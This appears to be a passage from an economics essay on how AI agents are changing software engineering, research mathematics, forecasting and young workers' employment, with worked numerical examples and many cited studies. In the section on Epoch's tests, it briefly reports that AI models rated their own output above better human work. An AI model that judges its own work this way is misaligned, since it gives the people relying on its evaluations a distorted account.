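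Employers seem to be favoring experienced engineers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (October 2026) reported that senior and AI-related roles were leading a recovery in software job listings, while employment of young developers had fallen by 20%. This pattern is equally compatible with senior engineers getting more out of agents and with agents doing the simple work that firms used to give to juniors. In the second case, seniors need not be any better at using agents.

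### Why a firm may automate a step that people do better

A software engineer may lose part of the job to a coding agent before the agent is better at it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a firm can save money by automating a step even when a person does it better, because of where the step falls in the sequence of tasks.

Their model treats a piece of work as a series of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or an AI can do it and a person can check the result. If the check finds a failure, the AI tries again. When each check takes t minutes and the AI succeeds with probability q, the step takes t/q minutes of human time on average. The firm can also let the AI run through several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, and have a person check only the end:

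human time for a chain = time to check the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

Each q is the AI's chance of success at one step. As in the O-ring model, the chain succeeds only if every step does.

Take a bug that an engineer can fix in three steps. The numbers are invented, and the times are in minutes.

| Step | Done by hand | Each check of the AI's work | AI's success rate | AI, including repeated checks |
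|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | 30 | 10 | 95% | 10.5 |
| Choose a remedy | 5 | 5 | 70% | 7.1 |
| Write and test the fix | 40 | 10 | 90% | 11.1 |

The engineer is better at choosing the remedy, which takes 5 minutes, or 7.1 if left to the AI. If the firm assigns each step to whichever takes less time, the engineer checks the fault the AI has found, chooses a remedy, hands the work back and checks the finished fix. This takes 10.5 + 5 + 11.1 = 26.6 minutes.

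If the AI does all three steps, it succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 60%. Each attempt needs one 10-minute check, so the average is 10/0.60, or 16.7 minutes per success. The AI's poor choice of remedies causes more failed attempts, but these add less time than stopping the work in the middle. Having the AI do all three steps would take less time than dividing them even if it chose the right remedy only 44% of the time.

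Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time and the whole chain fails about three times in four. Even so, the chain takes only 15.6 units of human time, compared with 35.4 when each step goes to the human or the AI, whichever is better at it.

These savings depend heavily on how quick and reliable the checks are. In the bug example, the chain loses its advantage if checking the finished fix takes 16 minutes instead of 10, as it might for an engineer who has not seen how the AI reached it. The model also assumes that a check catches every failure and that each new attempt is independent of the last. But a reviewer may miss a bad fix that passes the tests, and an agent that has misunderstood the problem may misunderstand it again. The slow reviews at Anthropic suggest that the assumptions about checking are the most worrying.

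The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues describe four steps, two easy for AI and two hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does best to use no AI. If the two easy steps are adjacent, a single check can cover both, and the firm gives both to the AI. An exposure score would be the same in both cases, since it ignores the order of the steps.

The researchers tested whether real work follows this pattern by combining ratings of what AI can do with data on how people use Claude. AI did runs of consecutive steps more often than would be expected by chance. It was more likely to do a given kind of step when it also did the neighbouring steps, and it did less of the work when the steps it could handle were scattered. For most occupations, the researchers had to ask a language model for the order of the steps, but they found the same patterns in business processes whose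 order practitioners had documented. The data fit the model, though firms might also automate neighbouring steps together because the steps have something else in common.

Small improvements in reliability can cause sudden changes in the job. If an agent succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time, it completes all ten only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes all ten 90% of the time, and a firm that used to check the work at several steps may decide to check it only at the end. Agents have improved in roughly this way. According to METR measurements quoted by Anthropic, the length of software tasks that a leading model could complete about half the time grew from four minutes of human work in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later.

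Demirer and colleagues say that better AI pushes engineers' pay both up and down, and the model does not settle which effect is larger. A firm may need only one person, perhaps less skilled, to check the output of a long chain. Or it may combine several old jobs into one and have to pay for someone who understands all of them.

### Has demand for engineers risen?

As with call centres, Amodei's prediction about demand depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. If agents double what each engineer produces and customers get the whole saving, the number of engineers rises by 41% when the elasticity of demand is 1.5 and falls by 29% when it is 0.5.

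Demand for software could well be more elastic than demand for customer support, since firms often have long lists of software they want to build or fix. Anthropic reports that developers saved about one billion sets of changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in 2025. By mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. People produce much more code when it costs less. But many of those changes may be worth very little, and firms can use agents to write more code without hiring more engineers.

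Job openings are a more direct test, but the comparison needs a sensible starting point. Pallás (2026), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, points out that American software job postings peaked before ChatGPT existed. If we compare today's openings with that peak, we blame AI for a decline that began before ChatGPT.

The most recent figures on demand for software engineers conflict. Tech Times UK reported a 15% rise in American software job listings. A month later, Rachitsky (2026) concluded in *State of the tech job market* that demand had stalled, using data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide and on job changes in the United States. Both could be right if firms outside the technology industry, such as banks and hospitals, are hiring more engineers while technology companies are not.

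Rachitsky found that product managers, who decide what a piece of software should do, were faring better than engineers. We would expect this if agents have made code easy to write and left people to choose what to build. But openings for designers, who also help decide what a product should be like, were at a record low.

Job openings are an incomplete measure of demand. They can increase because more people are leaving their jobs, and a firm can advertise a post without filling it. If demand for engineers were growing, employment and pay should eventually rise too. For now, the openings give Amodei's prediction only weak support. But they make a general collapse in demand look unlikely so far, even though agents already write most of the code at his company.

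His warning that the phase may be brief looks better supported. By Anthropic's count, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI development at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

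## Mathematicians and forecasters beside stronger machines

In 2026 AI caught up with or passed the leading experts in two more fields, research mathematics and forecasting. Mathematics changed especially fast. In February eleven mathematicians gave AI a week to solve ten research problems. Scientific American's article on the test, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians.

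In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. A month later, the mathematician Lauren Williams told The Washington Post (2026) that scientists still had to work out which questions were interesting, something AI had not yet mastered. By October, OpenAI was publishing hundreds of solutions to open problems.

### How much people contributed to three results

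On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

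Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that the papers completely solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems OpenAI posed. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal in research mathematics. The average result took about three hours of computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000.

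One of the strongest results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, whereas mathematicians had previously ruled out only a narrow region. The proof introduces a new technique and makes two existing methods compatible, so it builds on earlier human work. Leech and colleagues infer that the result needed far more than three hours of computing, because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for it.

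For most of the October results, people therefore posed the problems, wrote a prompt and checked the answer. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October proofs, so outsiders can't tell whether the other prompts contained useful hints. People had done more two months earlier. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's explanation that people had worked with the model to turn its ten proofs into manuscripts.

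Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were much more involved in their own results. They studied whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow reaches infinite speed in a finite time. In September they proved that several related sets of equations can do so under a smooth outside force. In November they released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of fluid flow, with no outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*

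The basic idea came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blowups with an outside force. Tao credited their earlier work in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, on the blog What's new. Buckmaster and Alpöge chose to extend that work. According to Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*, they went through many rounds with language models to get the details of the September proofs right. They held back another result at the time because a computer had not finished checking the proof and they had no presentable write-up.

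The third case involved mathematics that was already known. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians had since been trying to write one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company, decided to see whether Claude could make progress. In 11 days, Claude produced a complete proof of 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

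| | OpenAI's October papers | Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | OpenAI, from problems mathematicians had posed | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Peng |
| Who supplied the main idea? | Mostly the model, building on published work | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa began the approach; Buckmaster and Alpöge developed it with AI | Wiles and other mathematicians |
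| Who checked the result? | Lean for fewer than half of the papers; mathematicians have more to do | Lean | Lean, with a separate check by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard |
| Who explained it? | The model wrote the papers | The mathematicians, with help from AI | Mathematicians had already explained the 1995 proof |

These cases show that people can contribute very different amounts, but not how much difference each contribution made. Measuring that would require giving the same AI the same problem with and without the people. Anthropic came closest to this comparison when it repeated the Fermat project in November. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents finished the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them. The new proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

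The researcher may still have been needed the first time. The later agents ran a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas (smaller results used in the main proof) from the September project. Once people and machines had worked out how to divide up the problem, later agents could do without the person. An employer might likewise no longer need a worker who has spent months teaching an AI system how a process works.

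### What people still check

Checking a proof used to take specialists months. Lean can take over most of that work, but it checks only whether a proof establishes the statement typed into it. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but is false as typed, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept the statement as meaningful, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

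An expert can spot that mistake at a glance, but others are much harder to find. In October the company Axiom released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. To confirm that it proves the right theorem, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones. He thought the best evidence for the statement being right was that the system had proved it.

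About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think that a computer had checked everything.

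So the ability to write Lean code has become less scarce, and the ability to check that a formal statement expresses the intended theorem has become more valuable, at least for now. Mitchell Taylor uses Lean to check and improve his own papers, and his *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) offers instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model. AI complements Taylor's knowledge of his research and substitutes for the Lean specialist he might otherwise have needed.

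In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists (2026) accept that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but worry that rushing to put everything into Lean would do lasting damage. A library of formalized mathematics is useful only if its definitions fit together and later work can build on them. It is much less clear whether people will be better than AI at designing such a library in a few years.

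### When the goal is understanding

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It appeared on 11 September, before the October release. The medallists accepted that AI could solve major problems in many fields. But they described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and argued that the companies' pursuit of famous problems was harming mathematics. Within a week, more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration.

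They argue partly from how mathematics used to work. A mathematician who solved a famous problem nearly always had a new idea, which others then discussed, simplified and connected to what they knew until it could go into a textbook. Students also learned to ask good questions by spending years on problems. If AI supplies the answers, mathematicians may get neither the new ideas nor the practice in asking good questions.

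An AI system that can prove a conjecture from one prompt can substitute for mathematicians or complement them, depending on what people want from the proof. If a university or a company wants to know only whether the conjecture is true, the system is a substitute for the mathematician. If the goal is for people to understand why it is true, the proof is an input to further work, and a large supply of proofs makes the people who can explain them more valuable.

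If a specialist needed three months (an invented figure) to understand one of the 722 papers and explain it to colleagues, the whole collection would take about 180 years of work, or nearly two years for a hundred specialists. The model produced the papers far faster than that, so explaining the results, rather than proving them, would limit what mathematicians could learn from them.

As in the tutoring trials, the usual test of synergy does not apply when the outcome is what people learn. But AI can still do the teaching. If it explained each paper well enough that a specialist needed only one month, the same collection would take about 60 years of work, and two thirds of the demand for specialists' time would disappear. If the goal is human understanding, people have to do the understanding themselves, but that does not guarantee paid work for others who help them.

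In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a practical reason to pay mathematicians. He knew of no direct practical use for the October results, but was sure that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of things with them. He added that this is a reason to keep human understanding central only if we don't want AI to understand and apply the ideas for us too. That condition seems crucial to me, because anyone who cares only about the applications has no reason to prefer a human to an AI that applies the ideas better.

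Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that mathematicians already rely on arguments too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. He thinks interpreting AI's proofs may take "a village of mathematicians". If he is right, mathematicians could have plenty of work explaining proofs, although he also expects what counts as understanding to change.

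Buzzard's job is a small piece of evidence that someone will pay for explanation. A British research council gave him £1 million over five years to work on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but Anthropic completed one first. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he explains that he still has work to do because he promised to add basic objects from number theory to Lean's shared library and to create a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which differs from the one Anthropic used. He doubts that Anthropic will do this work. But the council awarded the grant before AI could write the proof, so it does not show what the council would fund now.

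### Professional forecasters against bots

Forecasters put probabilities on future events. They can't prove a forecast the way mathematicians prove a theorem, but they can eventually compare it with the outcome. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, AI programs that make their own forecasts. The questions ran from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points.

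Metaculus normally compares two forecasters with a logarithmic score. If p is the probability that the professionals gave to what actually happened, and q is the probability the bots gave it, then

professionals' lead on the question = 100 × ln(p/q).

If the professionals gave a 70% chance to an event that happened and the bots gave it 57%, the professionals would lead by about 20 points. They would lead by only 0.26 points if the bots gave it about 69.8%.

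The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the professionals give an event a 90% chance, the bots give it 99%, and it does not happen. The professionals gave the true outcome 10% and the bots gave it 1%, so the professionals score 230 points higher on that question. That one question would cancel an average bot lead of 0.26 points per question over almost 900 others, so an average gap that small is weak evidence of which team is better.

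Both teams had ten members and the bots were the best available, so the result doesn't mean an ordinary bot matches a typical professional. It also doesn't show whether people and bots together would beat the bots alone, because Wilson compared the two groups only with each other. A tie makes such a test promising, because if two equally good forecasters make different mistakes, averaging their forecasts cancels out some of the mistakes.

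There is a simple condition for this to work. Suppose neither side's forecasts are consistently too high or too low. Mixing in some of the person's forecast improves on the bot's only if

correlation between their errors < bot's typical error / person's typical error.

For example, suppose that both typically miss the best possible estimate by 10 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The average of the two forecasts typically misses by 8.9 points. If a better bot misses by 5 points while the person still misses by 10, the ratio on the right falls to 0.5. With the same correlation, giving the person any weight makes the forecast worse than the bot's alone. A simple average, for example, misses by 6.8 points.

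As in correspondence chess, a person can help less because the machine has improved. The correlation may also be high, since people and bots read much of the same news. But a forecaster with information the bots lack could help by changing the forecast only on questions where that information matters, much as radiologists could use a patient's history that the AI had not been given.

Someone also has to decide which questions are worth forecasting and write them so that everyone will later agree on the answer. A contest does not measure these skills, because all entrants get the same questions.

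### Answers that are easy to check

AI that can solve open problems in mathematics and match professional forecasters may still fall short at ordinary research work. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

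The models did best on a relatively well-defined task, analysing a data center, which two Claude models did as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it more likely that Claude was a biased judge in Anthropic's test of research judgement.

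Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, which judged the work by its own standard. Work below an employee's standard can also reduce the number of employees needed if someone can fix it quickly. The contrast with mathematics is still striking, and much of it probably comes from differences in how easily people can check the answers.

A reliable check helps in training, because developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers on a huge number of problems. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, suspected that the October results might come from clever use of Lean and artificial training data, with no benefit outside mathematics. He also complained that OpenAI had given almost no details of its method. The data from forecasting and software conflict with the idea that there is no benefit outside mathematics,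 but Epoch's results fit a weaker claim, that progress is slower where answers are hard to check.

A check also helps after training. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a success rate of 5%, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of including a correct answer. An employer can use Lean to test the attempts and keep any that are correct. Without a reliable check, someone who picks an attempt at random is right only 5% of the time, and a model that rates its own mistakes above better work is not much help in choosing.

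Forecasting is between the two. Past questions have known answers, so developers can train and test a bot on them. But if they run a bot 50 times on next month's election, they can only average the forecasts, because nobody can check which one is right until the election is over.

In open-ended work, such as deciding what a report should argue, an expert often has to judge whether the result is good. Experts stay useful as long as they can tell good work from bad more reliably than the machine can, even if they could not have produced it as quickly. Their position also depends on how hard it is to write down what they know. Mathematicians spent years building Lean and its library before AI could use them at this scale. Similarly, if a standard is clear enough for Epoch's staff to grade by, developers could use it to train the next models.

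## Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

Experts can judge a machine's work partly because they once did similar work, usually in their first jobs. If AI takes over the work that firms used to give beginners, it could hurt them while experienced people in the same occupations do well. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found this pattern in the payroll records of millions of Americans, but they treat it as an early warning and do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

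### The 19% gap

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms with more than 26 million employees. The researchers kept only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a change in ADP's clients would not look like a change in employment. That left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The researchers divided occupations into fifths by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could do or speed up each task. The most exposed fifth includes accountants, software developers and receptionists, and the least exposed includes cleaners, dishwashers and plumbers.

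The sample shows no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had kept pace in the exposed occupations, it would have risen from 100 to 110. Instead it fell to 89, so

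shortfall = 1 − 89/110 = 19%.

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. That growth also offset most of the decline in the more exposed occupations, and employment of young workers overall fell by only 2%. In the most exposed two-fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

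By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. It seems to have grown because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Departures became rarer in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and they fell at least as much in the most exposed. Layoff figures would therefore not show the change, because they don't count graduates who never get an offer.

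Women are more exposed than men. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll data, which is updated monthly, 44% of women work in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32% of men. Employment in that fifth has been falling by 4.5% a year among young women and by 2.5% a year among young men.

### Automating and complementary use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to separate uses of AI that replace workers from uses that help them. Claude itself sorts the conversations into types. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document. It counts as complementary use if the user works on a draft with Claude, asks it to explain something or has it check finished work.

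The researchers estimated how the change in employment from 2022 to 2026 varied with each kind of use, holding the other kind and total use constant. The table gives the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, between occupations one standard deviation apart. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 10% level.

| Age | More automating use | More complementary use |
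|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5* |

In these data, AI looks like a substitute for workers who have little more than schooling and a weak complement for workers who also have decades of experience. This bears on whether human capital will keep its value, because new graduates have mostly schooling and need a job to get experience.

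However, the categories describe how someone used Claude, not whose work it replaced. If a senior analyst works with Claude on a memo that a junior would once have drafted, the conversation counts as complementary even though the junior has lost the task.

### Reasons to doubt the size and the cause

Exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, as office work held up better in the pandemic. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. The other 17 came later, so a return to pre-pandemic levels cannot explain them, though some lasting change other than AI might.

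Exposed occupations also employ far more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations fell from 18 percentage points to 9 and was only marginally significant. If something else has been hurting young graduates, such as pandemic disruption to their education, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

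The pattern is much weaker in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the true gap could easily be zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and disagree most on education, health and public administration. The ADP sample contains too many large firms and no new ones, so some of the young people missing from it may have found work at firms outside it. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may also explain part of the difference.

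Comparisons within the same firm have also become less convincing. These remove anything that affects all of a firm's workers equally, such as a bad year for sales. Using this method, the August 2025 version of the study found a decline of about 11% in the most exposed fifth. After the researchers improved how they matched jobs to occupations, the estimate fell to about 5% and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up.

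Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, object that almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. Few firms could have reorganised around a chatbot within about six months of ChatGPT's release. They blame interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. Fabien Curto Millet is Google's chief economist, according to MIT Sloan's *AI and jobs*, so his employer has a stake in the answer, but the objection is a good one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab largely accepts it. With the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the lab thinks other causes probably explain the earlier part.

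Interest rates are a poor explanation for the later widening of the gap, which continued long after rates peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also barely changes the estimate. But that adjustment uses data from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies.

Remote work is harder to rule out. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) summarises a study by Lambert and Schindler, who found that AI exposure had little clear effect on junior hiring once they accounted for how many jobs people could do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the ADP data and found that the AI effect remained while the remote-work effect shrank. The two effects are hard to separate because most jobs that a language model can help with can also be done from home.

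### Studies that find little or no effect

Several other studies find that AI has had little effect on jobs so far. Many of them measure employment for all ages combined, which the payroll study also found to be stable. According to SIEPR, Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found that employment in highly exposed American occupations was fairly steady. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, compared occupations with similar workforces over three years and found no significant change in employment or unemployment where exposure had risen more. An earlier version of their paper had reported lower employment and higher unemployment, so the result seems to depend a good deal on method.

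A study of all workers could easily miss a change of the size that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. People aged 22 to 25 made up about 7.4% of employment in the payroll sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall in that group's employment reduces total employment by about 0.5% (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11).

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, measured exposure by combining what AI can do with what people use Claude for, giving more weight to automated uses. They found no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations. Similarly, SIEPR's figures show that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. But these figures can also miss people looking for a first job, because they normally classify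 unemployed people by their last job. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, though that figure covers graduates of every kind and AI may not be the reason.

Massenkoff and McCrory also found that young workers' entry into exposed occupations had fallen by 14% relative to other occupations. The estimate is barely statistically significant, but it is consistent with the payroll data. Both researchers work for Anthropic, which supplied the usage data for both studies.

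The most careful study to find no effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. They ruled out average effects larger than 2% on pay or hours. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change their total number of employees or their number of early-career workers.

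Yet early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, where the firms that adopted AI did not drive the decline. The two studies therefore show employment of young workers moving in the same direction, but differ on whether AI is responsible.

This is strong evidence against the idea that firms buy chatbots and stop hiring juniors. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because AI can also change hiring at firms that have not adopted it. An advertising agency without AI might lose clients to a rival that uses it, or hold off hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon. Comparing the two agencies would understate the effect. The Danish records also stop in 2024, before coding agents were widely used.

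An American study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, whose work Gan also summarises, reached a different conclusion about adopters. It used the employment histories of about 65 million workers and identified firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their business. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at those firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms, mostly because the adopters hired less, while senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. Both results could be right, because hiring specialists to build AI into a firm's operations goes much further than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. Firms that advertise such jobs may have been planning to cut junior hiring anyway.

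Hernæs found that employment in Norway had grown by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations since October 2022 and by 0.3% in the least exposed. The estimate for young workers was around zero but imprecise, so a moderate decline is still possible.

Studies broadly agree that AI has hardly changed overall employment so far, but they disagree about its effect on young workers. There is fairly good evidence that American firms have been hiring fewer young workers for jobs exposed to AI. However, estimates of the decline vary widely, and nobody has separated the effect of AI from the effects of remote work and other changes since the pandemic.

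### Knowledge from books and knowledge from practice

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI could hurt beginners more than experienced people in the same occupation because it replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as the rules for valuing a company's assets. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as an auditor's sense that a client's figures look too tidy. Language models learn mostly from text, so they should be better at tasks that need codified knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer.

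To test this, the researchers had a language model score about 7,500 job titles for how much of each kind of knowledge they required. Since November 2022, employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that need a lot of codified knowledge, and employment of older workers has grown faster in those that need a lot of tacit knowledge. After controlling for the share of graduates, the first pattern is no longer statistically significant, but the second still is. The data therefore give stronger support to the idea that experience has kept its value than to the idea that AI has replaced book learning.

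Gan scored 19,265 descriptions of work tasks to distinguish execution, which means producing a first version of something, from evaluation, which means judging whether it is right. In every period since 2012, employment grew more slowly in white-collar occupations that involve a lot of execution, with no break in the pattern after 2022. If AI is now replacing execution, it is continuing a trend that began well before ChatGPT and must have had other causes.

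The protection that tacit knowledge gives workers may also be temporary. The support agents' AI assistant learned the best agents' methods from recorded chats, and AlphaZero gained its experience of chess by playing against itself. Experience is therefore hardest for AI to replace in work that leaves few records and where nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was right.

### The return to experience

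If AI complements experience, employers should be willing to pay more for experience. The extra pay that comes with additional years of work, called the return to experience, should then rise in exposed occupations. There is little evidence of this so far.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that growth in base pay differed little by age or exposure. Among new hires, starting pay rose modestly faster for older people in exposed jobs, as the theory predicts. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for the young. After ChatGPT's release, pay rose somewhat faster for the youngest software developers than for older ones, although the difference has since narrowed. If the return to experience were rising, pay would have grown faster for the older developers.

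Average pay in an occupation can change simply because different people hold the jobs. Suppose an occupation has 80 experienced workers on $100,000 and 20 beginners on $50,000, so average pay is $90,000. If firms stop replacing beginners and only ten are left, the average rises to about $94,400, although nobody has had a raise. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in more exposed occupations, and a shift like this could have contributed. Dominski and Lee found average pay about 2% higher where exposure had risen more, and traced the difference to changes in the workforce and in the mix of full-time and part-time jobs.

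The payroll data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations and would probably respond to a change in demand before salaries. Salaries tend to adjust slowly, so the extra pay that experience brings could still rise. For now, the evidence that AI has made experience more valuable comes mostly from hiring and hardly at all from pay.

### Who becomes the next expert

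In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo analyse the old arrangement in which apprentices in effect pay for their training by doing routine work for less than it is worth. AI can undermine this arrangement by making that work cheap.

If a trainee's work is worth $50,000 a year to a firm, the firm can pay a $40,000 salary, spend $10,000 of senior people's time on supervision, and break even. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the trainee's work is worth only that much to the firm. Supervision still costs $10,000, so the firm breaks even only if the trainee pays it $5,000 a year. Few people straight out of college could afford that, even if the training would later make them valuable experts. The firm could cover the cost itself, but the trained worker might then leave for a competitor.

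The bargain could survive if AI made experts so productive that trainees were willing to borrow or accept very low pay to become experts. It could also survive if AI made training faster, as the assistant did for new support agents, because trainees would become useful to firms sooner.

Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models the same problem across generations. In the model, automating entry-level tasks raises output immediately but can slow later growth, because the next generation learns less from the current one. AI assistants can make up for part of the loss by helping people who never acquired the skill, but they can also weaken the incentive to learn it. The high-school students who learned less with an ordinary chatbot are a small example of this weaker incentive.

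Gan separates an immediate effect from a delayed one. If AI makes first drafts cheap, people produce more of them, and somebody has to check them. When there are more drafts than experts can check,

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (experts' capacity / capacity needed),

where m is the share of checking that machines can do. Suppose m is 20% and the experts can cover half of the rest. Then 60% of the work gets checked. If the number of drafts doubles, the share drops to 40%. At this stage experts become more valuable, and a firm that has stopped hiring juniors sees only the savings.

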